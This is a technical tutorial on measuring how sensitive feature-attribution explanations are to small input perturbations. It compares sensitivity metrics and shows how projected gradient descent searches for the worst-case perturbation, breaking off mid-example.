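# Worst-Case Sensitivity of Feature-Attribution Explanations, Measured with Projected Gradient Descent

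## Background: attributions, small perturbations and projected gradient descent

A feature attribution explains a single prediction by a machine-learning model. It scores each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) by how much it contributed to the output. For images, people usually view the scores as a heat map over the picture. These maps can change a great deal when the picture hardly changes. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) shows pairs of images in which no pixel value differs by more than 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The two images in a pair look the same to a person, and the classifier gives both the same label, but in the altered copy the high attribution scores have moved to features that a person would not consider important.

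This matters to anyone who acts on the map. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies a pathology image as malignant. A doctor may use the highlighted region to decide where to look more closely, what to look for in other patients, or where to take a biopsy. If an indistinguishable image would also be classified as malignant but with a different region highlighted, the biopsy site is arbitrary even though the diagnosis is stable. Similarly, suppose a model rates a loan applicant as a credit risk, the attribution puts most of the weight on existing debt, and the applicant spends a year paying it down. The attribution was a poor basis for that effort if a difference of a few dollars in reported income would have shifted the weight to another feature. Such changes can come from measurement error, but someone could also make them deliberately to draw attention away from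 the relevant features, and the unchanged label would make the manipulation hard to notice.

### Models and attributions

Here, a model is a function $f$ that takes $d$ features, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and returns one number. For a classifier, that number is the score of one class, usually the predicted class, and is often taken before the softmax step that turns scores into probabilities. An explainer is a method that takes the model and an input and returns an attribution $\Phi(x)$, a vector with one number per feature. A 224 × 224-pixel colour image has 150,528 features, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value.

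There is no ground truth for the correct attribution of a prediction, and researchers have proposed dozens of explainers based on different ideas of what a contribution is. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, sort many of them into two families. Gradient-based explainers use derivatives of the output with respect to the input. Removal-based explainers remove features and measure how the output changes. The broader term "perturbation-based" also covers methods that change features without removing them.

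### Gradient-based explainers

The oldest idea is to use the derivatives themselves. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight measures how much that pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the partial derivatives. The plain gradient is therefore

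$$\Phi(x) = \nabla f(x).$$

Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute values of the gradient and, for colour images, keep the largest of each pixel's three values. Computing the map requires only one backward pass through the network.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature, $\Phi_i(x) = x_i \, \partial f(x) / \partial x_i$. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) point out in *Not Just a Black Box* that this is a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero.

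Both methods look only at the slope where the input happens to lie, and the slope can be zero for a feature that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$ is the kinked function inside many neural networks. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the single feature accounts for the whole output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline $b$, such as a black image, to the input:

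$$\Phi_i(x) = (x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + \alpha (x - b)\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

In the example, with $b = 0$, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the feature's score is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$. The scores always sum to $f(x) - f(b)$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral.

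SmoothGrad deals with a different weakness. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, followed the derivatives for one pixel along a line between two images that look identical. The derivatives changed markedly along the way, while the classifier labelled every image on the line correctly. Smilkov and colleagues therefore average the gradient over $n$ copies of the input with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon_k$ added:

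$$\Phi(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \epsilon_k).$$

They found little visible change in the maps beyond 50 copies.

Two further methods also work backward from the output to the input, and the literature usually groups them with the gradient-based explainers, though they replace the ordinary derivative with a rule of their own. DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, compares every unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. Under its Rescale rule, a unit that turns $u$ into $v$ passes back the finite ratio $\Delta v / \Delta u$ in place of the derivative, where $\Delta$ marks the difference from the reference. The scores sum to the difference between the output and the reference output. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in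 *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced, starts with the output $f(x)$ as a quantity of "relevance" and shares it out layer by layer. A unit $i$ with activation $a_i$ and weights $w_{ik}$ to the units $k$ above it receives

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}} \, R_k,$$

so that each unit's share is proportional to what it fed forward, and the total stays the same from layer to layer. For networks made of piecewise-linear units, with the constant (bias) terms included in the denominators, the 2016 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues proves that this reduces to gradient times input.

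A single ReLU unit, $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$, an example from the DeepLIFT paper, shows how the methods differ. At $x = 9.9$ the output is 0, and so are the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT (the last two with a baseline of 0). At $x = 10.1$ the output is 0.1. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT give the feature 0.1, while the plain gradient is 1 and gradient times input is 10.1.

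### Perturbation-based explainers

The methods in this family need only the model's outputs. Occlusion is the simplest. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In one of their pictures, which shows a dog and a ball, the network's top label is "pomeranian" for most positions of the square and "tennis ball" when the square hides the dog's face. The attribution of a patch $p$ is the drop in output when the grey patch replaces it:

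$$\Phi_p(x) = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ replaced}).$$

Grey is only one possible replacement. Lin and colleagues distinguish a fixed baseline value, an average over values drawn from the data at large (the marginal distribution), and an average over values that fit the features still in place (the conditional distribution). We write $f(x_S)$ for the output when only the features in a set $S$ remain and one of these rules fills in the rest.

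Occlusion removes one patch while everything else stays, and this can mislead when features work together. Take $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, with 0 as the replacement value. Removing either feature wipes out the output, so occlusion gives each of them a score of 1, and the scores sum to twice the output. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) avoids the double counting with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. It averages what feature $i$ adds over all sets of other features that could already be present:

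$$\Phi_i(x) = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \not\ni i} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big( f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_S) \big).$$

Here each feature receives one half. The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so for most models the software uses a sample of them.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes two more methods. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) generates many copies of the input with some features masked, weights each copy by its similarity to the original, and fits a simple model, typically linear with few non-zero coefficients, to the outputs of the model being explained. The simple model's coefficients are the attribution. RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) also masks the input at random, but doesn't fit a model. A feature's score is, in effect, the average output of the model being explained over the masks that leave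 that feature visible.

### Small perturbations as norm balls

To ask how far an attribution can move under a "small" change, one has to fix what counts as small. The usual device is a norm ball of radius $r$, the set of all inputs $x'$ within distance $r$ of $x$. Two distances are common:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i|, \qquad \|x' - x\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}.$$

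An ℓ∞ radius of $r$ allows every feature to change by up to $r$, independently of the others. With $r = 8$ grey levels out of 255, a pixel with value 128 can take any value from 120 to 136. Papers that rescale pixels to the range from 0 to 1 write the same radius as 8/255, or about 0.031. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used radii of at most 16 levels in most of their experiments, reasoning that people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all.

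The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, so an ℓ2 radius limits the combined change across all features. A radius of 8 allows one value to change by 8 levels if the others stay fixed, or all 150,528 values of the image described earlier to change by about 0.02 of a level each. Changing every value by 8 levels gives an ℓ2 distance of about 3,100. Results for one norm therefore do not carry over to the other at the same radius.

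### Projected gradient descent as an attack on predictions

Researchers first searched these balls for adversarial examples, which are inputs with a slight, deliberate change that makes a classifier give the wrong label. To find one, an attacker looks for the point in the ball where the loss $L(x, y)$ is highest. The loss is high when the model gives the true class $y$ a low probability. There is no formula for that point in a deep network, but the gradient shows which small changes to the input raise the loss.

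The cheapest attack uses the gradient once. It moves every feature by the full radius, up or down according to the sign of its derivative:

$$x' = x + r \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

If the loss were linear, this would give the exact maximum over the ℓ∞ ball. In a real network the gradient changes with the input, so a direction that was right at $x$ may be wrong a few grey levels away. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time. Each step changed each pixel value by one level, then clipped any value that differed from the original by more than the radius. Their rule gives ten steps for a radius of 8.

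Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated this procedure as a case of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimisation under constraints, and started it from a random point in the ball. Each iteration computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns any point outside the ball to the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ ball the projection clips each feature separately. For an ℓ2 ball it shortens the whole displacement from $x$ to length $r$ and keeps its direction, and the step usually follows the gradient itself instead of its signs. The steps climb, so "ascent" would be the more accurate word; the usual name comes from describing the same procedure as descent on the negative of the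 loss.

For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues trained their network against PGD with a radius of 8, a step size of 2 and seven steps. Under these settings, the random start might move a pixel value from 128 to 131. If its derivative stays positive, the first two steps take it to 133 and 135. The third takes it to 137, and the projection puts it back to 136, where it remains unless the derivative changes sign. PGD updates every other value in the image in the same way at the same time.

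### From the prediction to the explanation

Nothing in this loop requires the quantity being climbed to be a loss. Ghorbani and colleagues kept the ball and the signed steps and changed the objective. In place of a high loss, they looked for an attribution as different as possible from the original:

$$\max_{x'} \; D\big(\Phi(x), \Phi(x')\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le r \ \text{ and } \ \mathrm{class}(x') = \mathrm{class}(x).$$

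Here $D$ measures how far apart two attributions are, for instance by counting how many of the most important pixels in one are not among the most important in the other. When $D$ is a plain distance and the ball is the only constraint on the search, the maximum is the explainer's max-sensitivity at $x$.

The second condition, the prediction constraint, requires an attack on an explanation to leave the predicted label unchanged, whereas an attack on a prediction succeeds by changing it. Without this constraint, the search could reach an input that the model assigns to another class, for which a different attribution might be appropriate. The constraint fixes only the predicted class, so the model's confidence in that class can vary.

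A model that resists the first kind of attack can still be vulnerable to the second. It can label every image in the ball correctly while its attribution map moves from one part of the picture to another. In the pathology example, the model correctly labels both images "malignant", so a test that checked only the labels would not reveal the problem.

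## How explanation sensitivity is defined

The attack of Ghorbani and colleagues works with any distance $D$ between two attributions, and most measures of sensitivity differ in their choice of that distance. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, use a plain norm, and their formula for max-sensitivity is

$$S_{\max}(x, r) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)\|.$$

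The formula contains two norms, one for inputs and one for attributions, which can differ. In their experiments, Yeh and colleagues use an ℓ∞ ball for the input and, by default, the ℓ2 norm for the attribution. The definition applies to any explainer because it requires only the attributions.

The appendix of the same paper gives an example of a two-feature function, with the plane divided into diagonal strips. The output is continuous across the borders, but the plain gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) from one strip to the next. Moving from (20, 11.9) to (20, 12.1) raises the output from 16 to 16.1 and changes the gradient from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which shifts all the attribution from the first feature to the second. The gradient's max-sensitivity over any ball that reaches across the border is therefore $\|(1,0) - (0,1)\|_2 = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$.

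### The local Lipschitz estimate

A year earlier, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, had proposed a closely related measure, which divides the change in the attribution by the change in the input:

$$L(x, r) = \max_{0 < \|x' - x\| \le r} \frac{\|\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)\|}{\|x' - x\|}.$$

This is a local version of the Lipschitz constant, the standard bound on how fast a function can change. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola restricted it to a ball around each input because very different inputs need not have similar explanations. They searched for the maximum with Bayesian optimisation, which doesn't need gradients, and allowed 200 evaluations per input (40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower). For categorical data, where a small continuous step means little, they compared each input only with other real inputs within the radius. They did this for COMPAS,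 a dataset of criminal defendants, drawing the comparison inputs from about 600 test records.

The two measures are linked by a simple inequality. No point in the ball is further than $r$ from $x$, so the change in the attribution is at most $L(x, r)$ times $r$. If the explainer is also differentiable, let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of every score with respect to every feature. Adding up these derivatives along the line from $x$ to $x'$ shows that the ratio cannot exceed the largest norm of $J$ in the ball. Together,

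$$\frac{S_{\max}(x, r)}{r} \;\le\; L(x, r) \;\le\; \sup_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|J(x')\|.$$

For the plain gradient, $J$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the model. For example, if $f(x) = x^3$, $x = 1$ and $r = 0.1$, the gradient $3x^2$ rises from 3 to 3.63 at the edge of the ball, so the max-sensitivity is 0.63. The Lipschitz estimate is 6.3, and the largest second derivative in the ball is 6.6. For a smooth explainer and a small ball of known radius, any one of these three quantities can be used to approximate the other two.

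The first inequality requires the ball and the ratio to use the same norm. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched an ℓ∞ box but measured distances in ℓ2. A corner of the box lies $r\sqrt{d}$ from its centre, so the bound becomes $L(x, r)\, r \sqrt{d}$. For an image with $d = 150{,}528$ values, this bound is 388 times looser.

### Why the ratio can be unbounded

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each linear region and jumps at the border to the next, as in the strip example. The point (20, 11.9) lies about 0.071 from the nearest border in a straight line, so the Lipschitz estimate there is 1.41 / 0.071, or 20. At (20, 11.999) the estimate is 2,000, and it grows without limit as the point approaches the border. The explainer's derivative is also uninformative, because it is zero inside every strip and undefined on the border.

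Max-sensitivity stays at 1.41 throughout. More generally, if no attribution in the ball is longer than $G$, then no two of them are more than $2G$ apart. The gradient of a ReLU network with finitely many linear regions has such a limit. Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity for this reason. The inequality still holds near a border, but the bound is very loose. At (20, 11.999) with a radius of 0.2, the upper bound is 400 and the true value is 1.41.

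Unlike max-sensitivity, the Lipschitz estimate distinguishes abrupt changes in an attribution from gradual ones. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen et al., 2022) points out that a bound on max-sensitivity does not require continuity, so the attribution may jump anywhere inside the ball. An explainer whose attribution jumps after a step of 0.001 can get the same max-sensitivity score as one whose attribution changes gradually towards the edge. The difference matters if the concern is measurement error rather than an attacker who can use the whole ball.

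Subhash and colleagues also describe an average version, which replaces the maximum with the expected change over random points in the neighbourhood. They note that a few isolated points can determine the maximum even where the attribution is otherwise smooth. The average is also easier to estimate, because random samples give an unbiased estimate of it. But it does not measure worst-case sensitivity. If the attribution changes completely in one thousandth of the neighbourhood, the average barely increases, even though an attacker only needs to find a point in that region.

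### Absolute and relative change

Suppose an explainer returns the scores (3, 4) and the worst perturbation in the ball changes them to (3, 3.5). The max-sensitivity is 0.5. Now multiply every score by 1,000. The heat map looks exactly the same, since software usually rescales the colours, but the max-sensitivity is 500. Dividing by the size of the original attribution removes the factor:

$$S_{\mathrm{rel}}(x, r) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \frac{\|\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)\|}{\|\Phi(x)\|}.$$

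The original attribution has length 5, so the relative max-sensitivity is 0.1 before and after the multiplication.

Factors like this are common in practice. Storing pixels on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255 multiplies the plain gradient by 255. It multiplies the Lipschitz estimate by 255², about 65,000, because the input distances also shrink by a factor of 255. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call their ratio unitless, but for the plain gradient it depends on the units of the input. Scores also vary between explainers, and in the single-unit example of the previous section they ranged from 0.1 to 10.1 for the same prediction. An absolute measure would favour explainers that return small numbers, so switching to a relative measure can change which explainer looks most stable.

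The relative measure can be misleading when $\|\Phi(x)\|$ is close to zero. Consider a model with one feature that outputs the probability $f(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-100x})$. At $x = 0.1$ the probability is almost 1, the curve is nearly flat, and the gradient is only 0.0045. Moving the input to 0.08 raises the gradient to 0.0335. The absolute change of 0.029 is small compared with the model's gradient of 25 at $x = 0$, but the relative change is 6.4. If the explainer instead uses the score before it is converted to a probability, $100x$, the gradient is 100 everywhere and both measures are zero. A large relative score can thus come from a confident prediction and a small denominator, without any meaningful change in the map. The relative measure is undefined where the attribution is exactly zero.

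Yeh and colleagues define max-sensitivity as an absolute change, but their experiments depart from this definition by first scaling the explanations to unit norm, "to allow fair comparisons". They do not specify whether they divide the perturbed input's explanation by its own norm or by the norm of the original explanation. Some of their scores exceed 2. If the norm is ℓ2, they cannot have scaled the two explanations separately for those results, because two vectors of unit length are at most 2 apart.

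Captum, a library of explainers for PyTorch models, cites the same definition for its function `sensitivity_max`, but its source code computes the relative version, dividing each change by the norm of the original attribution. If that norm is exactly zero, the code replaces it with 1 and so returns the absolute change for that input. It has no safeguard for a norm that is very small but not zero.

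By default, Captum draws 10 random points from an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.02 around the input and returns the largest resulting change in the explanation, measured in the ℓ2 norm. On pixels scaled from 0 to 1, this radius is about 5 grey levels. Many image models expect pixels that have then been divided by a standard deviation of around 0.23, and on that scale 0.02 is about one grey level. The function does not check whether the model still predicts the same class. Users can replace the random sampling with their own perturbation function.

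### Relative input stability and its variants

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, make both parts of the Lipschitz ratio relative. Their relative input stability (RIS) is

$$\mathrm{RIS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\| \dfrac{\Phi(x) - \Phi(x')}{\Phi(x)} \right\|_p}{\max\left( \left\| \dfrac{x - x'}{x} \right\|_p, \; \epsilon_{\min} \right)},$$

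where $x'$ ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted class. Despite the name, a higher value means a less stable explanation. The small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero when the two inputs are almost identical.

RIS divides feature by feature inside the norms, so it behaves quite differently from relative max-sensitivity. Suppose the scores change from (3, 4, 0.001) to (3, 4, 0.011). The relative change of the whole vector is 0.01 / 5 = 0.002. In RIS, the third feature alone changes by 1,000 per cent, which makes the numerator 10, so a feature too small for a reader of the explanation to notice determines the result. A score of exactly zero makes the numerator undefined, since $\epsilon_{\min}$ protects only the denominator, and black pixels cause the same problem on the input side. Any implementation needs an extra rule for these cases, and the values it returns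 can depend heavily on that rule.

Two variants replace the change in the input with a change inside the model. Agarwal and colleagues argue that an explanation should vary where the model's behaviour varies, even if the inputs are close and the label is the same. They illustrate this with a small network trained to separate two classes of points in the plane. All their perturbed points kept the original label, but for some of them the hidden-layer activations were close to those of the other class. Relative representation stability (RRS) therefore uses the activations $h(x)$ of a hidden layer, and relative output stability (ROS) uses the logits $z(x)$, the class scores before softmax. Both keep the numerator of RIS, here written $N(x, x')$:

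$$\mathrm{RRS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{N(x, x')}{\max\left( \left\| \frac{h(x) - h(x')}{h(x)} \right\|_p, \epsilon_{\min} \right)}, \qquad \mathrm{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{N(x, x')}{\max\left( \| z(x) - z(x') \|_p, \epsilon_{\min} \right)}.$$

ROS divides by the absolute change in the logits, so multiplying all the logits by a constant alters the score. RRS requires access to the network's internals, whereas ROS needs only its outputs.

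A Lipschitz constant connects the input and representation versions. If a layer moves its activations by at most $L_h$ times the distance the input moves, and if relative changes are computed with whole norms and not feature by feature, then

$$\mathrm{RIS}(x) \le L_h \, \frac{\|x\|}{\|h(x)\|} \, \mathrm{RRS}(x).$$

Agarwal and colleagues print the fraction inverted, but the preceding line of their derivation leads to this form. In their experiments on three tabular datasets, the median RIS was always below the median RRS and ROS. The three denominators measure different things, so this does not mean that explainers are more stable with respect to the input, and only explainers scored with the same variant can be compared. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) still lists all three among the existing stability metrics.

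### Scaling both maps to unit length

Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, a paper that introduces a new form of Integrated Gradients, normalise in another way. They scale the original and the perturbed map to unit length separately, and then also divide by the size of the perturbation. Apart from small constants that prevent division by zero, their score is

$$\max_{\delta} \; \frac{1}{\|\delta\|_2} \left\| \frac{\Phi(x)}{\|\Phi(x)\|_2} - \frac{\Phi(x + \delta)}{\|\Phi(x + \delta)\|_2} \right\|_2,$$

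where $\delta$ runs over 10 random perturbations of at most 0.02 per value. The norm on the right depends only on the angle $\theta$ between the two maps and equals $2 \sin(\theta / 2)$. If a perturbation doubles every score, this measure is zero, while relative max-sensitivity is 1. For someone who looks only at a heat map with rescaled colours, zero is the better answer. For someone who reads the scores as amounts, it is not.

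Martino and Tschiatschek call the result "Max Sensitivity", but dividing by $\|\delta\|_2$ makes it a Lipschitz-type ratio, on a considerably different scale. Uniform noise of up to 0.02 on the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 image has an ℓ2 length of about 4.5, so the score can hardly exceed 2 / 4.5, or 0.45. For a 299 × 299 image the limit is about 0.33, so the same rotation of the map gets a lower score on the larger image.

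### Ranks and top features

People who use an explanation often look only at the few features with the highest scores. Rank measures compare the order of the features and ignore the scores themselves. Spearman's correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks: it is 1 if the order is unchanged and −1 if it is reversed. Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring features that the two maps have in common. If $T_k(x)$ is the set of the top $k$ features at $x$,

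$$\mathrm{overlap}_k(x, x') = \frac{|T_k(x) \cap T_k(x')|}{k}.$$

Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant affects neither measure, so there is no need for normalisation.

Distance and rank can disagree about which of two perturbations did more damage. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, give an example with six features of a person:

| Feature | Original map | Map A | Map B |
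|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Income | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Education | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Spouse | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Race | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Age | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Map A is slightly closer to the original in ℓ2 distance. Yet in map A "spouse" has replaced "income" among the top three features, whereas map B has the same top three as the original. The other measures of this section can be worked out from the same numbers:

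| Measure | Map A | Map B | More damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 distance | 0.58 | 0.60 | B |
| Relative ℓ2 distance | 0.35 | 0.36 | B |
| ℓ2 distance after scaling both maps to unit length | 0.35 | 0.29 | A |
| Spearman correlation | 0.81 | 0.88 | A |
| Top-3 overlap | 67% | 100% | A |

Much of map B's distance comes from a general shrinking of the scores, and scaling both maps to unit length reverses the order. So part of the disagreement here comes from the normalisation rather than from using a distance. The gap between 0.58 and 0.60 is also small. Chen and colleagues add an image example with a wider contrast in overlap, in which the map closer in ℓ2 distance shares 36 per cent of its top 50 pixels with the original and the other shares 92 per cent.

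Overlap has blind spots too. Savings loses more than 40 per cent of its score in map B, and the overlap is still perfect. Conversely, if the third and fourth features have almost equal scores, a negligible change can swap them and reduce the top-3 overlap to 67 per cent. To capture how close such a swap is, Chen and colleagues measure the gap between a top feature $i$ and a lower one $j$, averaged along the line from the original input to a random perturbed one:

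$$\Theta_{ij}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'} \int_0^1 \big[ \Phi_i(x_t) - \Phi_j(x_t) \big] \, dt, \qquad x_t = (1 - t)\,x + t\,x'.$$

This quantity is called ranking thickness. It varies continuously with the scores, but because it averages over perturbations, a large value does not rule out an input in the ball where the two features swap ranks.

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, turn overlap into a worst-case measure. For an explainer that returns a set $T(x)$ of relevant features, their sensitivity is

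$$S_{\mathrm{set}}(x, r) = 1 - \min_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \frac{|T(x') \cap T(x)|}{|T(x)|}.$$

The formula in their paper has a maximum instead of the minimum. This must be a mistake, because the ball includes $x$ itself, where the overlap is complete, so the formula would always give 0. With the minimum, the score is 0 if the set of relevant features never changes and 1 if some input in the ball shares no relevant feature with the original. For comparison, two random selections of 20 per cent of the features share a fifth of their members on average, which gives a score of 0.8. Hsieh and colleagues tested a random explainer on the top 20 per cent of pixels in handwritten digits, and it scored 0.85.

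### What a report of sensitivity has to state

Subhash and colleagues complain that papers on explanations use the same term for different quantities, and max-sensitivity is a good example. Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, report a max-sensitivity of about 0.08 for plain gradient maps. In the main results of Yeh and colleagues, the scores of gradient maps range from 0.56 to 1.16. The two papers use different images and networks, and without matching settings the gap cannot show that one set of explanations is more robust. The settings vary widely from one work to the next:

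| Work | Divides the change by | Perturbation | Same class required | Summary over inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola | size of the perturbation | ℓ∞, 0.1 | no | plot of 100 inputs |
| Yeh and colleagues | norm of the attribution | ℓ∞, 0.1 | no | mean of 50 inputs |
| Agarwal and colleagues (RIS) | each score, then the relative input change | Gaussian noise, 0.05 | yes | median of 100 inputs |
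| Captum (defaults) | norm of the attribution | ℓ∞, 0.02 | no | none, one score per input |
| Martino and Tschiatschek | norm of each map, then size of the perturbation | ℓ∞, 0.02 | no | median of 64 images |

Three of the five choices needed to interpret a score are the norms for the input and the attribution, the radius together with the scale of the features, and the normalisation. The true maximum cannot decrease as the radius grows, because a larger ball contains the smaller one. It is also at least as high in an ℓ∞ ball as in an ℓ2 ball of equal radius, because the ℓ∞ ball contains the ℓ2 ball. The score can be left unnormalised, normalised by the original attribution, or normalised feature by feature, or each map can be normalised by its own length.

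The fourth is the prediction constraint. Dropping it can raise the maximum but never lower it, because the search then has more inputs to choose from. The score also depends on which class the explainer explains at the perturbed input. Martino and Tschiatschek keep the original class throughout. If the explainer instead uses the class predicted at the perturbed input, the score can mix a change in the explanation with a change in the class being explained.

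The last choice is how to combine the scores of many inputs. Suppose nine inputs have a relative max-sensitivity of 0.5 and a tenth, whose attribution is close to zero, has 200. The mean is about 20.5 because of the tenth input's small denominator. The median is 0.5, but it would be the same if the tenth explanation had changed by a large absolute amount. Reporting a high percentile beside the median, and the absolute change for the inputs above that percentile, helps distinguish the two cases.

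## How projected gradient descent searches for the worst perturbation

These sensitivity measures all contain a maximum over a ball of inputs, and projected gradient descent searches for it by moving uphill from a starting guess. The search adjusts the perturbation $\delta$ in the perturbed input $x + \delta$, while the original input $x$, the model and the class being explained stay fixed.

### The steps in order

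The search needs an objective with a slope it can follow. For max-sensitivity the natural choice is the squared distance between the two attributions,

$$D(\delta) = \|\Phi(x + \delta) - \Phi(x)\|_2^2,$$

which peaks at the same point as the distance itself and has a simpler derivative. Top-$k$ overlap and Spearman's correlation do not work as objectives. They stay constant until two features swap ranks and then jump, so their slope is zero almost everywhere. An attacker who wants to lower the overlap has to climb some smoother quantity and measure the overlap afterwards.

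Next comes the starting point. If $J$ is again the matrix of derivatives of every score with respect to every feature, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla D(\delta) = 2\, J(x + \delta)^\top \big( \Phi(x + \delta) - \Phi(x) \big).$$

At $\delta = 0$ the bracket is zero, so the gradient is zero for any differentiable explainer. The objective is at its minimum there, and a search that starts at that point cannot move. Using the distance without the square does not help, because it has a kink at $\delta = 0$, like $|z|$ at $z = 0$. The search therefore starts away from $\delta = 0$, usually at a random point in the ball. For an ℓ∞ ball, this means drawing each entry of $\delta$ at random between $-r$ and $r$.

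Ghorbani and colleagues nevertheless start at the original image. Their top-$k$ attack can do so because its objective is minus the total score of the $k$ features that ranked highest at the outset, rather than a distance from the original map, and this sum usually has a nonzero gradient at the original image. Their algorithm prescribes the same start for another attack, which tries to move the map's centre of mass as far as possible from its original position. That objective is a distance, so the algorithm as printed gives no direction for the first step, and an implementation has to perturb the image slightly first.

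From the starting point, the search repeats the same signed step and projection as an attack on predictions, but uses $D$ in place of the loss. *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (2021) writes the attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues in this form. Pixels must also stay within their valid range, so a pixel with value 252 can rise only to 255 even if the radius is 8. Clipping each pixel to the tighter of the two limits keeps the image valid.

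The steps have to be long enough in total to cross the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues allow 300 steps of 0.5 with a radius of at most 8, which is more than enough. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, take 10 steps of 0.01 with a radius of 1. If the step and the radius refer to the same norm, their search can move at most a tenth of the radius from where it starts. They use the scores to compare training methods with the settings held fixed, but a search this short gives a poor estimate of the maximum over the whole ball.

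Steps of fixed length can overshoot a peak and bounce around it, so the last point is not always the best one. Ghorbani and colleagues return the point with the highest objective among all visited points that keep the original label. To estimate max-sensitivity, one then repeats the search from other random starting points and takes the largest change found across all runs.

### An example with two features

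Take the function

$$f(x) = x_1^2 + 0.2\, x_1 x_2 + 0.5\, x_2^2$$

and explain it with the plain gradient, $\Phi(x) = (2x_1 + 0.2x_2, \; 0.2x_1 + x_2)$. At $x = (1, 1)$ the attribution is (2.2, 1.2), which has length 2.506. A perturbation $\delta$ changes it by $(2\delta_1 + 0.2\delta_2, \; 0.2\delta_1 + \delta_2)$, and the squared length of this change has the gradient

$$\nabla D(\delta) = (8.08\,\delta_1 + 1.2\,\delta_2, \;\; 1.2\,\delta_1 + 2.08\,\delta_2).$$

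Let the ball be an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1, here a square, and let the step size be 0.05. Two searches with different starting points go as follows:

| Start | Stage | $\delta$ | $\nabla D(\delta)$ | Change in attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.02, 0.01) | start | (0.02, 0.01) | (0.174, 0.045) | 0.044 |
| | after step 1 | (0.07, 0.06) | (0.638, 0.209) | 0.169 |
| | after step 2 | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.928, 0.328) | 0.251 |
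| (0.02, −0.03) | start | (0.02, −0.03) | (0.126, −0.038) | 0.043 |
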